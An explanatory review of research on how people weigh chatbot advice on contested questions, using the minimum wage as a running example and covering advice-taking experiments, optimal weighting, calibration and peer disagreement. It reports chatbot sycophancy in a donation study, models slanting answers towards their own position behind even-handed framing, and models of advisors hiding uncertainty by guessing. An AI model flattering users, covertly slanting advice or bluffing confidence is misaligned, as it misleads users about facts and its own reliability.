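# How people weigh chatbot advice on contested questions, and how models should signal reliability

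## What it means to weigh a chatbot's advice

Advice taking is what a person does with someone else's opinion before settling on an answer. Psychologists call whoever supplies the opinion the advisor. For a growing number of people, the advisor is a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary prose. Some of the questions people ask it are contested, meaning that informed people or political groups disagree about the answer. The person asking usually has a view already and has to decide how much to change it in response to the chatbot's answer.

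Suppose a user believes that raising the minimum wage by a third would cut teenage employment by 10%. The user asks a chatbot, which estimates the loss at 2%, and after thinking it over settles on 7%. It is easy to measure how far the user moved but much harder to judge whether that was far enough, because that depends on how reliable the chatbot is on this subject, which the user may never find out.

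### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to measure how far advice moves a person's answer is a judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) answers a question, receives an advisor's answer, and then answers again. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical one with 30 undergraduates. Each student first estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, giving low and high figures meant to contain the true date with 95% probability. The students then saw each question again, along with their own earlier estimate and another student's. In Yaniv's sample item, the student had dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and "advisor K" had dated it to 1830. The student could use or ignore the advice in giving a final estimate.

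The students did not learn the right answers during the session, but they earned a bonus of one shekel for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well. The advisor changed from question to question, so students could not learn how often any one advisor was right.

Yaniv's measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

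For the minimum-wage user, this is (7 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.375. The user moved three of the eight percentage points from their own estimate to the chatbot's. A weight of 0 would mean staying at 10%, 0.5 would mean moving halfway to 6%, and 1 would mean adopting the chatbot's 2%. The final estimate is therefore a weighted average of the two opinions: 0.375 × 2 + 0.625 × 10 = 7. This weight is slightly higher than laboratory studies usually find. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range for averages.

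### What the formula leaves out

If the chatbot had also answered 10%, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined. Near-agreement causes problems too. If the chatbot had answered 9.5%, a user who moved from 10% to 9% would have a weight of 2, which is hard to interpret as a share. Researchers commonly trim such values to the range from 0 to 1. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) did so in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, noting that such values make up less than 5% of cases.

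A more serious gap is that the formula doesn't measure changes in confidence. In their first experiment, Schultze and his co-authors had 27 students estimate the distances between European capitals, then gave them advice that differed from their own guesses by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, students left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time, which counts as ignoring the advice under the formula. Yet this was also where their confidence rose most; the gain disappeared once the advice was some 35 to 40% away. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found the same thing with high-quality advisors. They pointed out that people already tend to be overconfident, so an advisor who agrees with them can make them much more confident but hardly more accurate. If a chatbot confirmed a user's estimate of 10%, its advice would have no measurable weight,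 even though it might have a real effect on the user's politics.

An average weight can also be misleading when people respond differently to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu found that weights cluster in three places, because some people reject the advice, some adopt it fully, and some compromise. If five of eight users stay at 10% and three move to the advised 2%, the average weight is 0.375, although nobody settled on 7%. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose replacing the ratio with a regression that predicts final judgments from first judgments and advice. The regression lets the weights differ from person to person and avoids dividing by the gap between the first judgment and the advice.

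When users want a yes or no rather than a number, as when they ask whether the minimum wage reduces employment, researchers measure agreement (how often the final answer matches the advice) or switching (how often people abandon their first answer for the advisor's). Agreement overstates influence, since a user who already believed "yes" also agrees with a chatbot that answers "yes". Switching can only be measured if the user had a first answer, and *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that people who use a chatbot as their primary source may never have formed one.

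### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an advisor will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of adopting the advice or acting on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems and concluded that researchers cannot tell from ratings of trust whether people rely on the right advice. People can also rely on an advisor they do not trust much, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload as reasons to do so.

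Trust can also rise with no visible change in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a ChatGPT model, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more convincing. Average donations were £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. This may be partly because both kinds of advisor suggested nearly the same sum when they named one (£36.7 and £35.9). The result is therefore only weak evidence that people ignored the chatbot, though it is better evidence that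 trust ratings cannot replace measures of behaviour.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance means adopting advice that is wrong, or giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants; underreliance means rejecting good advice or giving it too little weight. For yes-or-no questions with a known answer, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which person and advisor at first disagree:

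| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the advisor |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Underreliance |

This approach leaves out cases where the person and the advisor agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice. Someone who was wrong, heard the same wrong answer and stayed wrong may not have listened. Raees and Papangelis found that about half the studies in their review count such a person as overrelying anyway, so rates of overreliance from different studies may not be comparable. The other common approach keeps two separate scores, one for switching when the advice is right and one for keeping the original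 answer when the advice is wrong. Both scores are necessary because a person who always follows the advice gets full marks on the first and zero on the second.

For numerical estimates, the right weight to give advice depends on how accurate the advisor is. A weight of 0.375 would be too low for an advisor with an excellent record on labour economics and too high for one that guesses.

### Calibration and discrimination

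Users rarely know how accurate an advisor is, so they look for signs, and the most obvious is how sure the advisor sounds. Whether this sign is useful depends on two properties of the advisor's confidence.

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a chatbot says it is "80% sure" of each of a hundred answers, it is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 60 are.

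Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot answers a hundred questions, says it is 70% sure of each answer, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. Now suppose it says it is 90% sure of fifty answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% sure of the other fifty, 25 of which are right. Its accuracy and calibration are unchanged, but the user now knows which answers to check first.

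Someone judging a single answer, such as the 2%, needs discrimination to know whether it is one of the better answers and calibration to know how much better. Measuring either property requires a long run of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong, which is often impossible to get on contested questions.

### Facts, forecasts and questions of value

A contested question may be about a fact ("Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?"), a forecast ("What will happen to teenage employment next year?") or a value ("Should the minimum wage be raised?"). People mix these together in conversation, but they differ in whether anything could ever show that the advisor was right.

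Whether a given rise in the minimum wage left fewer teenagers in work than there would otherwise have been is a factual question with an answer. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the rise, so economists have to estimate it, and they have disagreed for decades. In *US Minimum Wages*, Dube compares two studies. A 1992 study by Neumark and Wascher found that a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with 1 to 3% fewer teenagers in work, while Card and Krueger's comparison of fast-food chains in New Jersey and Pennsylvania found no loss. For a rise of one third, the 1992 range implies a loss of about 3 to 10%. The user's 10% is at the upper end of that range, and the chatbot's 2% is between the lower end and zero.

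More data has not settled whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. In *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025) estimated that California's $20 minimum for fast-food workers had reduced employment by about 3.5% after two years. In *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) tried 32 specifications on the same two data sets and found both positive and negative effects. A Berkeley study by Michael Reich, which Fortune (2026) reported, used different data and found that pay rose 11% and employment did not fall.

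Even summaries of the minimum-wage literature leave different impressions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, highlights a count by Neumark and Shirley in which 79.3% of American papers estimate a negative effect on employment. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered 88 studies and found that in the typical published one, job losses cancel only about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. Both can be true, since most estimates may be negative and small. But a user who hears only the first finding will probably change their view differently from a user who hears only the second. On a question like this, evidence can refute an advisor's extreme claim, such as that no study finds job losses, but it can show that an advisor is right only to the extent that the estimates agree.

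Forecasts are the easiest to score. If the chatbot gives a 70% chance that fewer teenagers will be in work a year from now, the official count will show whether that happened. One result proves little, because an advisor who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten, but a few hundred forecasts are enough to measure both calibration and discrimination. However, the count will not settle the factual dispute about the minimum wage, because a recession could cut teenage employment in a year when the minimum wage had no effect on it.

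No count or study can show that an advisor was right about whether the wage should go up. Two people who both accept the 2% can still disagree about whether higher pay for many workers is worth job losses for a few. They can also agree on the policy for incompatible reasons. The test material for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) includes pairs of replies that recommend the same course of action based on different values, and a user might well accept the recommendation but reject the value behind it. Users can still check the facts in such advice. Because the value judgments have no correct answer against which to measure overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes, such as whether users achieved their own goals.

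### The chatbot as an advisor

Yaniv's students received only a letter and a number, but a chatbot supplies much more, in the same fluent prose on every subject. A human economist who knows the minimum-wage literature may well hesitate when asked about vaccines. A chatbot often gives no such cue, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that its range can create an illusion of competence at everything. They also cite research in which people struggled to use a model's successes in one field to predict where it would fail in another.

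A chatbot gives reasons on demand, and at length. In the donation experiment, the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisors, and was far more likely to explain its recommendation. Reasons give a user something to examine, which a bare answer such as "1830" does not, but they also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

A chatbot also responds to what the user says, so its advice depends partly on who is asking. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of £36.7. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, which fits sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Models can also favour their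 own position. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) documents replies that leaned towards the model's side of a question whichever way the user leaned, with the same even-handed framing for both users. It is not obvious which tendency is stronger on a given question. Either way, the chatbot's answer may depend on what the user has told it. Yaniv's students could treat advisor K's date as independent of their own guess because K had never seen it, but a user who opens by mentioning 10% cannot treat the chatbot's 2% in quite the same way.

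In a long exchange, it is also harder to separate the user's first estimate, the chatbot's advice and the user's final estimate. The user may accept an argument from the third reply, reject the conclusion in the fifth and end up with a different question from the one they started with. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose tracking influence turn by turn.

Finally, users seldom see a score for a chatbot's advice. People who hear a weather forecast find out the next day whether it was accurate, but someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage gets no such feedback. Models do have test scores, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that 85% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, means much to an everyday user. That score also doesn't measure how well a model answers questions about the minimum wage.

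## Theory: how much weight advice deserves

If the user had one accuracy score for the chatbot on questions like the minimum wage and another for their own guesses, they could calculate the right weight for the advice. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero. The standard deviation is then the typical size of those errors, and the error variance is the square of the standard deviation.

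### Combining two estimates

If the user gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final estimate is w times the chatbot's error plus (1 − w) times the user's own. When both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the variance of the final error is

w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_J²

where σ_A is the advisor's typical error and σ_J is the user's (J for judge). A larger w lets in more of the chatbot's error and keeps out more of the user's. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at wσ_A² = (1 − w)σ_J², and solving for w gives

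w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²)

The best weight for the advice is the user's error variance divided by the sum of the user's and the chatbot's error variances. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same formula by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely.

If the user is typically off by 4 percentage points and the chatbot by 2, the chatbot's answer should get a weight of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The user who started at 10% and heard 2% should then end up at 3.6%, well below the 7% they settled on. The final estimate has a typical error of about 1.8 points, a little better than the chatbot alone, because the user's guess contains some information that the chatbot's answer lacks.

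The formula also gives a standard for judging how people use advice. Researchers often treat 0.5 as the correct weight, but *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on these experiments, points out that this is right only if the advice is exactly as reliable as the person's own estimate. Advice from a random number generator, for example, deserves no weight. The weights of 0.2 to 0.3 that laboratory studies usually find would be about right for an advisor with three times the person's error variance, but too low for an advisor as reliable as the person.

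### Slant and shared errors

Now suppose the chatbot's estimates of job losses are 4 points too low on average, on top of its random error of 2. Averaging reduces random error, as Yaniv (2012) notes, but the result approaches the truth only if the bias is small. If the user doesn't know the direction of the bias and so can't correct for it, the chatbot's mean squared error, 2² + 4² = 20, replaces its variance in the formula. The weight on the chatbot's estimate falls to 16/(16 + 20), or about 0.44, and the user's revised estimate should be about 6.4%.

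A user who knows the slant can do better by correcting for it before weighting the advice. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) makes this point about economic forecasts, noting that the classic weights assume unbiased forecasts and that a correction can improve both individual forecasts and combinations of them. Here the user would add 4 to the chatbot's 2%, give the corrected 6% a weight of 0.8, and arrive at 6.8%. This is close to the answer without the correction, but the typical error falls from 3.0 points to 1.8. On a contested question, however, people who disagree about the truth will also disagree about the slant, and someone convinced that the loss is 10% will think an accurate chatbot is biased.

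Errors can also be correlated, for instance because the user and the chatbot both learned from the same newspaper coverage. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_A) / (σ_J² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Jσ_A)

With typical errors of 4 for the user and 2 for the chatbot, and no slant, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises the weight on the advice from 0.8 to 0.875. At 0.5 the weight is 1, because the user's error is then just the chatbot's error plus extra noise, so the user's estimate adds no information. At 0.75 the weight is 1.25, which means going past the advice, from 10% to 0%. When both tend to miss in the same direction and the user misses by more, the truth probably lies on the far side of the chatbot's answer. If the two are equally accurate, the weight stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation, but averaging helps less as the correlation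 rises. Averaging two independent estimates with typical errors of 4 gives an error of 2.8, and a correlation of 0.5 raises that to 3.5.

Few people could apply this formula to a chatbot. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that even professional forecasters with long records estimate these correlations poorly, and that combinations which ignored them did better in large comparisons. But users can avoid creating a correlation. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, note that advice improves accuracy most when advisors judge independently, and that people sometimes reduce this independence by sharing their own preliminary conclusion when they ask. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot would have answered 2%, but the user mentions their own estimate of 10% and the chatbot moves a quarter of the way towards it, to 4%.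 A user who gives that answer a weight of 0.8 ends up at 5.2% instead of 3.6%, because their own opinion has been counted twice.

### Averaging, choosing or weighting

Someone who doesn't know the error variances might use a simpler rule. In 2009 Soll and Larrick compared averaging the estimates with choosing whichever one seems better. Their model, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, depends on how much the judge and advisor differ in ability, how likely the judge is to notice the difference, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging does better in most situations, but choosing does better when either the judge or the advisor is clearly better and easy to identify. The advantage of choosing grows if they share a bias, which averaging cannot cancel.

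Bednarik and Schultze added weighting to the comparison and allowed the judge to be wrong about the ratio of the two error variances. The table applies their formulas to the unslanted chatbot, whose error variance is a quarter of the user's. "Accurate" here means having a small error variance. The figures are typical errors in percentage points, and the user's typical error without advice is 4.0 points.

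| Strategy | User correctly sees the chatbot as four times as accurate | User sees it as a third more accurate | User sees it as slightly less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Choosing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Weighting | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Weighting works best for a user who judges the chatbot correctly, and its results worsen only gradually as that judgment becomes less accurate. Choosing works fine until the user wrongly decides that they are the better judge and disregards the advice. Averaging doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, which is an advantage when that opinion is badly wrong.

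Averaging your estimate with an advisor's improves accuracy on average unless the advisor's error variance is more than three times yours, in which case it makes you less accurate. Even the chatbot with the 4-point slant would reduce the user's typical error from 4 to 3. Averaging is therefore a reasonable default for a user who has little idea how good the chatbot is, provided the question has a numerical answer and the chatbot is not much worse than the user.

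### Yes-or-no questions

If the user asks whether the minimum wage costs jobs at all, there is nothing to average, but there are probabilities to revise. Suppose the user is 60% sure that a claim is true, and an advisor who is right 80% of the time says it is false. The user's starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The advisor would wrongly reject a true claim 20% of the time and correctly reject a false one 80% of the time, so a rejection divides the odds by four:

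1.5 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 claims that a well-calibrated user is 60% sure of, 60 are true and 40 are false. The advisor rejects 12 of the true ones and 32 of the false ones, so 12 of the 44 rejected claims are true. If the advisor had agreed, the user's confidence should have risen to 86%. A user who starts at 80% and is contradicted should drop to 50%, and one who starts at 90% should still believe the claim, at 69%.

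An answer that goes against an advisor's known leaning deserves more weight than one that follows it. An advisor that leans towards "false" might reject 95% of false claims but also 35% of true ones. If half of all claims are true, this advisor is also right 80% of the time. Yet its rejection should only lower the user's confidence in a claim from 60% to 36%, while its agreement should raise it to 95%.

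If an advisor's confidence discriminates well between its right and wrong answers, the user can weigh each answer by that confidence rather than by the advisor's average accuracy. If the advisor is also well calibrated, a user who is 60% sure of an answer should drop to 14% when the advisor contradicts it with 90% confidence, and should not move at all when the advisor contradicts it with 50% confidence.

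These calculations assume that the user's 60% already reflects their evidence and that the advisor's errors are independent of it. Both assumptions fail if the user's view came from an earlier conversation with the same chatbot.

### Learning about the claim and the source together

The 80% also needs a basis. Users who don't know a source's track record tend to judge the source partly by what it tells them, which is reasonable up to a point.

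Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a source is fully reliable, meaning that it asserts a claim if and only if the claim is true. Otherwise it answers yes or no at random. The source asserts a claim that the listener considered only 10% likely. A reliable source would do this with probability 0.1 and a random one with probability 0.5, so the probability that the source is reliable becomes

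(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32.

The listener's belief in the claim rises from 10% to 39%, while their trust in the source falls by more than half. For a second listener, who started with 90% belief in the same claim, trust rises to 0.63/0.78 = 0.81 and belief rises to 98%.

The two listeners now disagree less about the claim but more about how far to trust the source. When the source next asserts something unrelated that both consider 50% likely, the first listener will raise that estimate to 66% and the second to 90%. Both began with the same trust in the source and followed the rules of probability. An outside check on the original claim would correct whichever of them was wrong, but such checks are seldom available for contested questions. Two users with different politics could therefore come to trust the same chatbot to very different degrees, even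 if neither makes any mistake beyond those already in their starting views.

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) used climate science to test whether people learn in this double way. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans, who imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated how likely this claim was to be true. They also rated how skilled and how biased the scientists on each side were.

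Among the 847 participants who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the agreeing scientists' perceived skill by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Both increases make sense, because a field might reach near-unanimity through competence or through groupthink. Changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for about 45% of the total effect on belief in this sample, and for 40% and 9% in two others, so it is uncertain how much of the effect depends on these changes.

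Responses varied widely between individuals. When the imagined agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief in climate change. Some of this is probably noise, since even a one-point drop on the scale counted. But changes in the scientists' perceived skill helped predict who reacted this way, while age, education and party did not.

Orchinik and colleagues also tried to directly change how people viewed the scientists. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised the scientists' perceived skill by about 2 points and belief in climate change by 2.4 points, beyond the effect of the agreement. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias also raised perceived skill by about 2 points, but did little to change perceived bias.

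These results support the general idea that people draw conclusions about a source from what it tells them. They give less support to the pattern in the worked example, where sceptics and believers revise their trust in opposite directions. Republicans and Democrats started from different positions but updated in broadly similar ways. The participants were also answering hypothetical questions about a whole profession, not responding to a single advisor who contradicted them.

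### Disagreement between equals

In both worked examples the listener's own starting view counts as evidence. Philosophers have asked whether it should when the person on the other side is an epistemic peer, someone with the same evidence who is just as good at judging it. On the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

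1. Before thinking about the question, a person expects that if they and their peer disagree, each is equally likely to be right.
2. The mere fact that they disagree, with no outside check, cannot show which of them is the better judge.
3. If the person could reasonably favour their own answer, the disagreement would be evidence that the peer had made the mistake, and so that the peer was the worse judge.
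4. The person should therefore consider both answers equally likely to be right.

Elga supports the third step by imagining a series of horse races. Two friends watch each finish and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them could be 70% confident of being right in every dispute, then after enough disputes that friend could be almost certain of having the better eyesight, without learning any of the results. Elga finds this absurd, and he seems right.

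David Christensen, another philosopher sympathetic to splitting the difference, adds a requirement of independence, which says that a person must decide who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A person can still reject an absurd answer. If two people divide a restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reject the second answer. Elga explains that, before doing the sums, the first person would already have expected to be right if the other's answer looked insane. A user can dismiss an absurd answer from a chatbot on the same grounds.

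Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects equal weight because it leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two peers study the same material. One becomes 80% confident in a hypothesis and the other 20%, and the material actually supports 20%. Equal weight requires both to move to 50%. Kelly argues that a reasonable belief depends on all the evidence a person has, which, once the peers compare views, includes the material as well as their two opinions about it. If both must move to 50% whatever the material supports, the material no longer affects what they should believe. Kelly accepts that the peer who judged correctly should perhaps move a little, but not as far as the one who was wrong.

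In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30% confidence, but one peer misreads it as supporting 70% and the other 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable opinion, although neither peer had a good reason for confidence close to that. A defender could reply that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable belief but not sufficient. Kelly answers that, in the first case, two people would then have the same evidence and the same 50% confidence, but only one of them would be reasonable.

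Kelly also thinks equal weight depends on the assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, an assumption many philosophers reject. If 70% and 65% are both reasonable responses to the same studies, it is unclear why two people who hold them, and know that both are reasonable, should have to change. Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who follows the equal weight view must become less confident in it, because some of the philosophers whom Elga would count as peers reject it.

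Kelly is persuasive about which of two people has the better-founded belief. The view is less useful as guidance, because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who has read it correctly. How much this matters depends on what evidence the user has. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only the two opinions, and not the evidence behind them, can do no better than adopt a view midway between them. A user with a vague impression of the minimum-wage literature is close to that situation, while one who has read the studies can check the chatbot's reading against them.

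Politics creates a problem for the first premise. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even if she sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If she set aside the related questions too, Elga argues, she would have set aside so much that there would be no fact about how reliable she thought Beth was. Either way, Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's opinion.

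This answers the objection that the view would make everyone give up their political convictions, but it also means that people will mostly find their peers among those who already agree with them. Elga replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and that people often have to shift their opinions a fair amount towards those of someone who differs from them only a little on the linked questions. Still, a conservative and a progressive user could each rate a chatbot by its answers on related issues and, like the two listeners above, reach opposite conclusions about whether it deserves any weight. A record of scored forecasts would give them a common standard for judging its forecasts. For disputed facts, they might agree on how accurately the chatbot reports what the studies found, but they have no similar standard for values.

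### Deferring on moral questions

Some philosophers doubt that anyone should defer on a moral question, even to an advisor who is more likely to be right. Deferring here means adopting a verdict because the advisor gave it, without understanding the reasons for it.

The argument for giving advice more weight is that ignoring a better judge can harm other people. If some moral answers are better than others, some advisors will find them more often. A restaurant owner deciding whether to support a higher minimum wage has money at stake and may know that this distorts their judgment, so it seems sensible for them to give extra weight to the opinion of someone with nothing to gain. Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view, still finds it plausible that most people are too confident in their controversial political and philosophical opinions.

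One objection to deference is that nobody can tell who the better judge is, because moral verdicts can't be checked against results. Partial checks exist, such as whether an advisor knows the relevant facts and treats similar cases alike. The model in the donation experiment did poorly on consistency. It was far more generous when the researchers asked it directly than when it advised participants, although the participants' circumstances may explain some of the gap. A defender of deference can reply that people have no independent check on their own moral judgment either, so the objection would also count against trusting oneself.

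A second objection is that taking a verdict from an adviser doesn't bring understanding. Someone who accepts that the wage should go up but can't say why won't know what to think if the proposed rise doubles, and couldn't justify their vote to a worker who lost a job because of it. This is a good reason to keep asking questions, but it doesn't show that a person who has to vote tomorrow should rely on the worse of two judgments.

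The most basic objection is that moral claims may express a person's values rather than describe facts. If so, "right 80% of the time" has no meaning for them, and neither the weighting formula nor the odds calculation applies. An advisor could then help only by supplying facts and pointing out where the person's values conflict.

A user can benefit from a chatbot without settling that question. The chatbot will give reasons on request, so the user can test its argument about who loses jobs against their own values and treat its conclusion as a reason to think further. Full deference makes most sense when the user has a specific reason to distrust their own judgment, as the restaurant owner does, and the advisor passes the available checks.

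### Why an advisor may hide uncertainty

All these calculations assume that the advisor reports honestly. Economists have studied why an expert who wants to look accurate might not, even with no interest in what the listener decides. They call this "reputational cheap talk" because sending a message costs nothing and the expert cares only about seeming well informed.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives a private signal about the world and makes a report. An evaluator later sees the truth and compares it with the report to judge the expert's ability. The simplest version has the same structure as the reliable-or-random source above, since an abler expert is more likely to have received a real signal instead of noise. Suppose the expert's signal is right 70% of the time, everyone already thinks the answer is "yes" with 80% probability, and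 the signal points to "no". The odds of "yes" fall from 4 to about 1.7, so the expert still thinks "yes" is 63% likely. An expert who wants to look competent will therefore say "yes" whichever way the signal points. The evaluator can foresee this, and so learns nothing from the report.

In this version, honest reporting is stable only if the starting probability is between 30% and 70%. With richer signals, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is almost never stable. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme prediction looks like the result of a bad signal. Experts can instead be tempted to exaggerate if they know how able they are and evaluators take their stated beliefs literally. Suitable payments can restore honesty, an idea related to the scoring rules researchers use to test stated probabilities.

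*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) examines experts who have no answer to give. In its model, some experts are incompetent and some questions are unanswerable. Competent experts learn the answer if there is one and can tell when there isn't, while incompetent experts learn nothing.

Suppose half the experts are competent, half the questions are answerable, and everyone who lacks an answer admits it. Two thirds of those who say "I don't know" are then incompetent, so the client gives an expert who admits ignorance a one-in-three chance of being competent. Now suppose the client can check answers against the truth. An expert who guesses correctly looks certain to be competent, while one who guesses wrong has shown only that they didn't know, and is still given a one-in-three chance. The client has no grounds for a harsher conclusion, because a competent expert facing an unanswerable question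 has the same reason to guess as an incompetent one. Since guessing can improve an expert's reputation and can't harm it, experts who lack an answer will guess rather than admit it, even when the client can check.

Checking whether a question was answerable can help experts admit when they don't know. If a competent expert says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, the client will confirm that it was unanswerable, so the expert has an excuse. A confident answer to such a question shows that the expert is incompetent. Incompetent experts can't tell which questions are unanswerable, and will sometimes still bluff. Backus and Little find that this check works only if the client also checks the answers or the experts care at least slightly about the quality of the decision.

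Both models need only a reward for appearing accurate, so they could apply to a chatbot even though it has no career to protect. A developer could create that reward by training the chatbot on ratings that favour confident answers, or on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a mistake. On contested questions, Backus and Little's remedy may also be easier to apply than ordinary fact-checking. If a chatbot reports that estimates of the job losses run from zero to about 10%, anyone can compare that range with the published studies, even though nobody can look up the true figure.

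## Laboratory experiments with human advisors

Laboratory experimenters can measure or preset the errors of both the advisor and the person advised, then check whether people give advice the weight it deserves. Most experiments present the advice as another person's estimate. Some use a statistical model or a simulated agent, which is much simpler than a chatbot but lets the experimenter set exactly how accurate the advice is.

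### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 samples totalling 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, so someone who started ten points away from an advisor typically finished about six points away.

The average weight of 0.39 is above the 0.2 to 0.3 that Himmelstein and Budescu give as the usual range, and it may be too high. The pooled results were skewed in a way that suggests some studies with low weights were never published. Researchers also tend to set negative weights to zero, which raises averages. Even 0.39 is below the 0.5 that advice deserves when the advisor is as accurate as the person receiving it. People give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants because it competes with their own opinion, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting.

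How the advisor was described affected the weight participants gave the advice more than anything else Bailey and colleagues could test. The average weight was 32% when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice, for instance by calling the advisor an expert. Bailey and colleagues regard 48% as close to rational, but people probably discount experts too, because an expert deserves more weight than an equal. Participants' age and sex made no detectable difference, nor did how individualistic their country was.

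The small gap between 32% and 37% suggests that people treat an unknown advisor almost as warily as a bad one. Bailey and colleagues explain this with Yaniv and Kleinberger's idea that people fear an average advisor's bad advice more than they value the good. But when Bailey and colleagues took features of the task into account, they found that people gave poor advisors less weight than neutral ones, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

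Bailey and colleagues also conclude that an advisor's perceived quality predicts how much weight people give the advice, while real accuracy does not. Their claim about real accuracy is weak, because accuracy did predict the weight when they tested it alone. They left it out of the combined analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the results.

### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight doesn't show the three clusters that Himmelstein and Budescu found. An average of 0.39 could come from a group in which 40% ignore the advice, 10% adopt it, and the other half move 58% of the way toward it. Those who compromise give the advice slightly more than equal weight, but the average is below equal weight (0.5) because so many people ignore the advice.

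To separate these cases, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied a two-stage model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. In the model, a person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. Compromise was the most common choice overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied a great deal, and in some more people declined the advice than compromised. So even when two experiments find the same average weight on advice, people in one may need a reason to consider the advice at all, while people in the other may need a reason to move further towards it.

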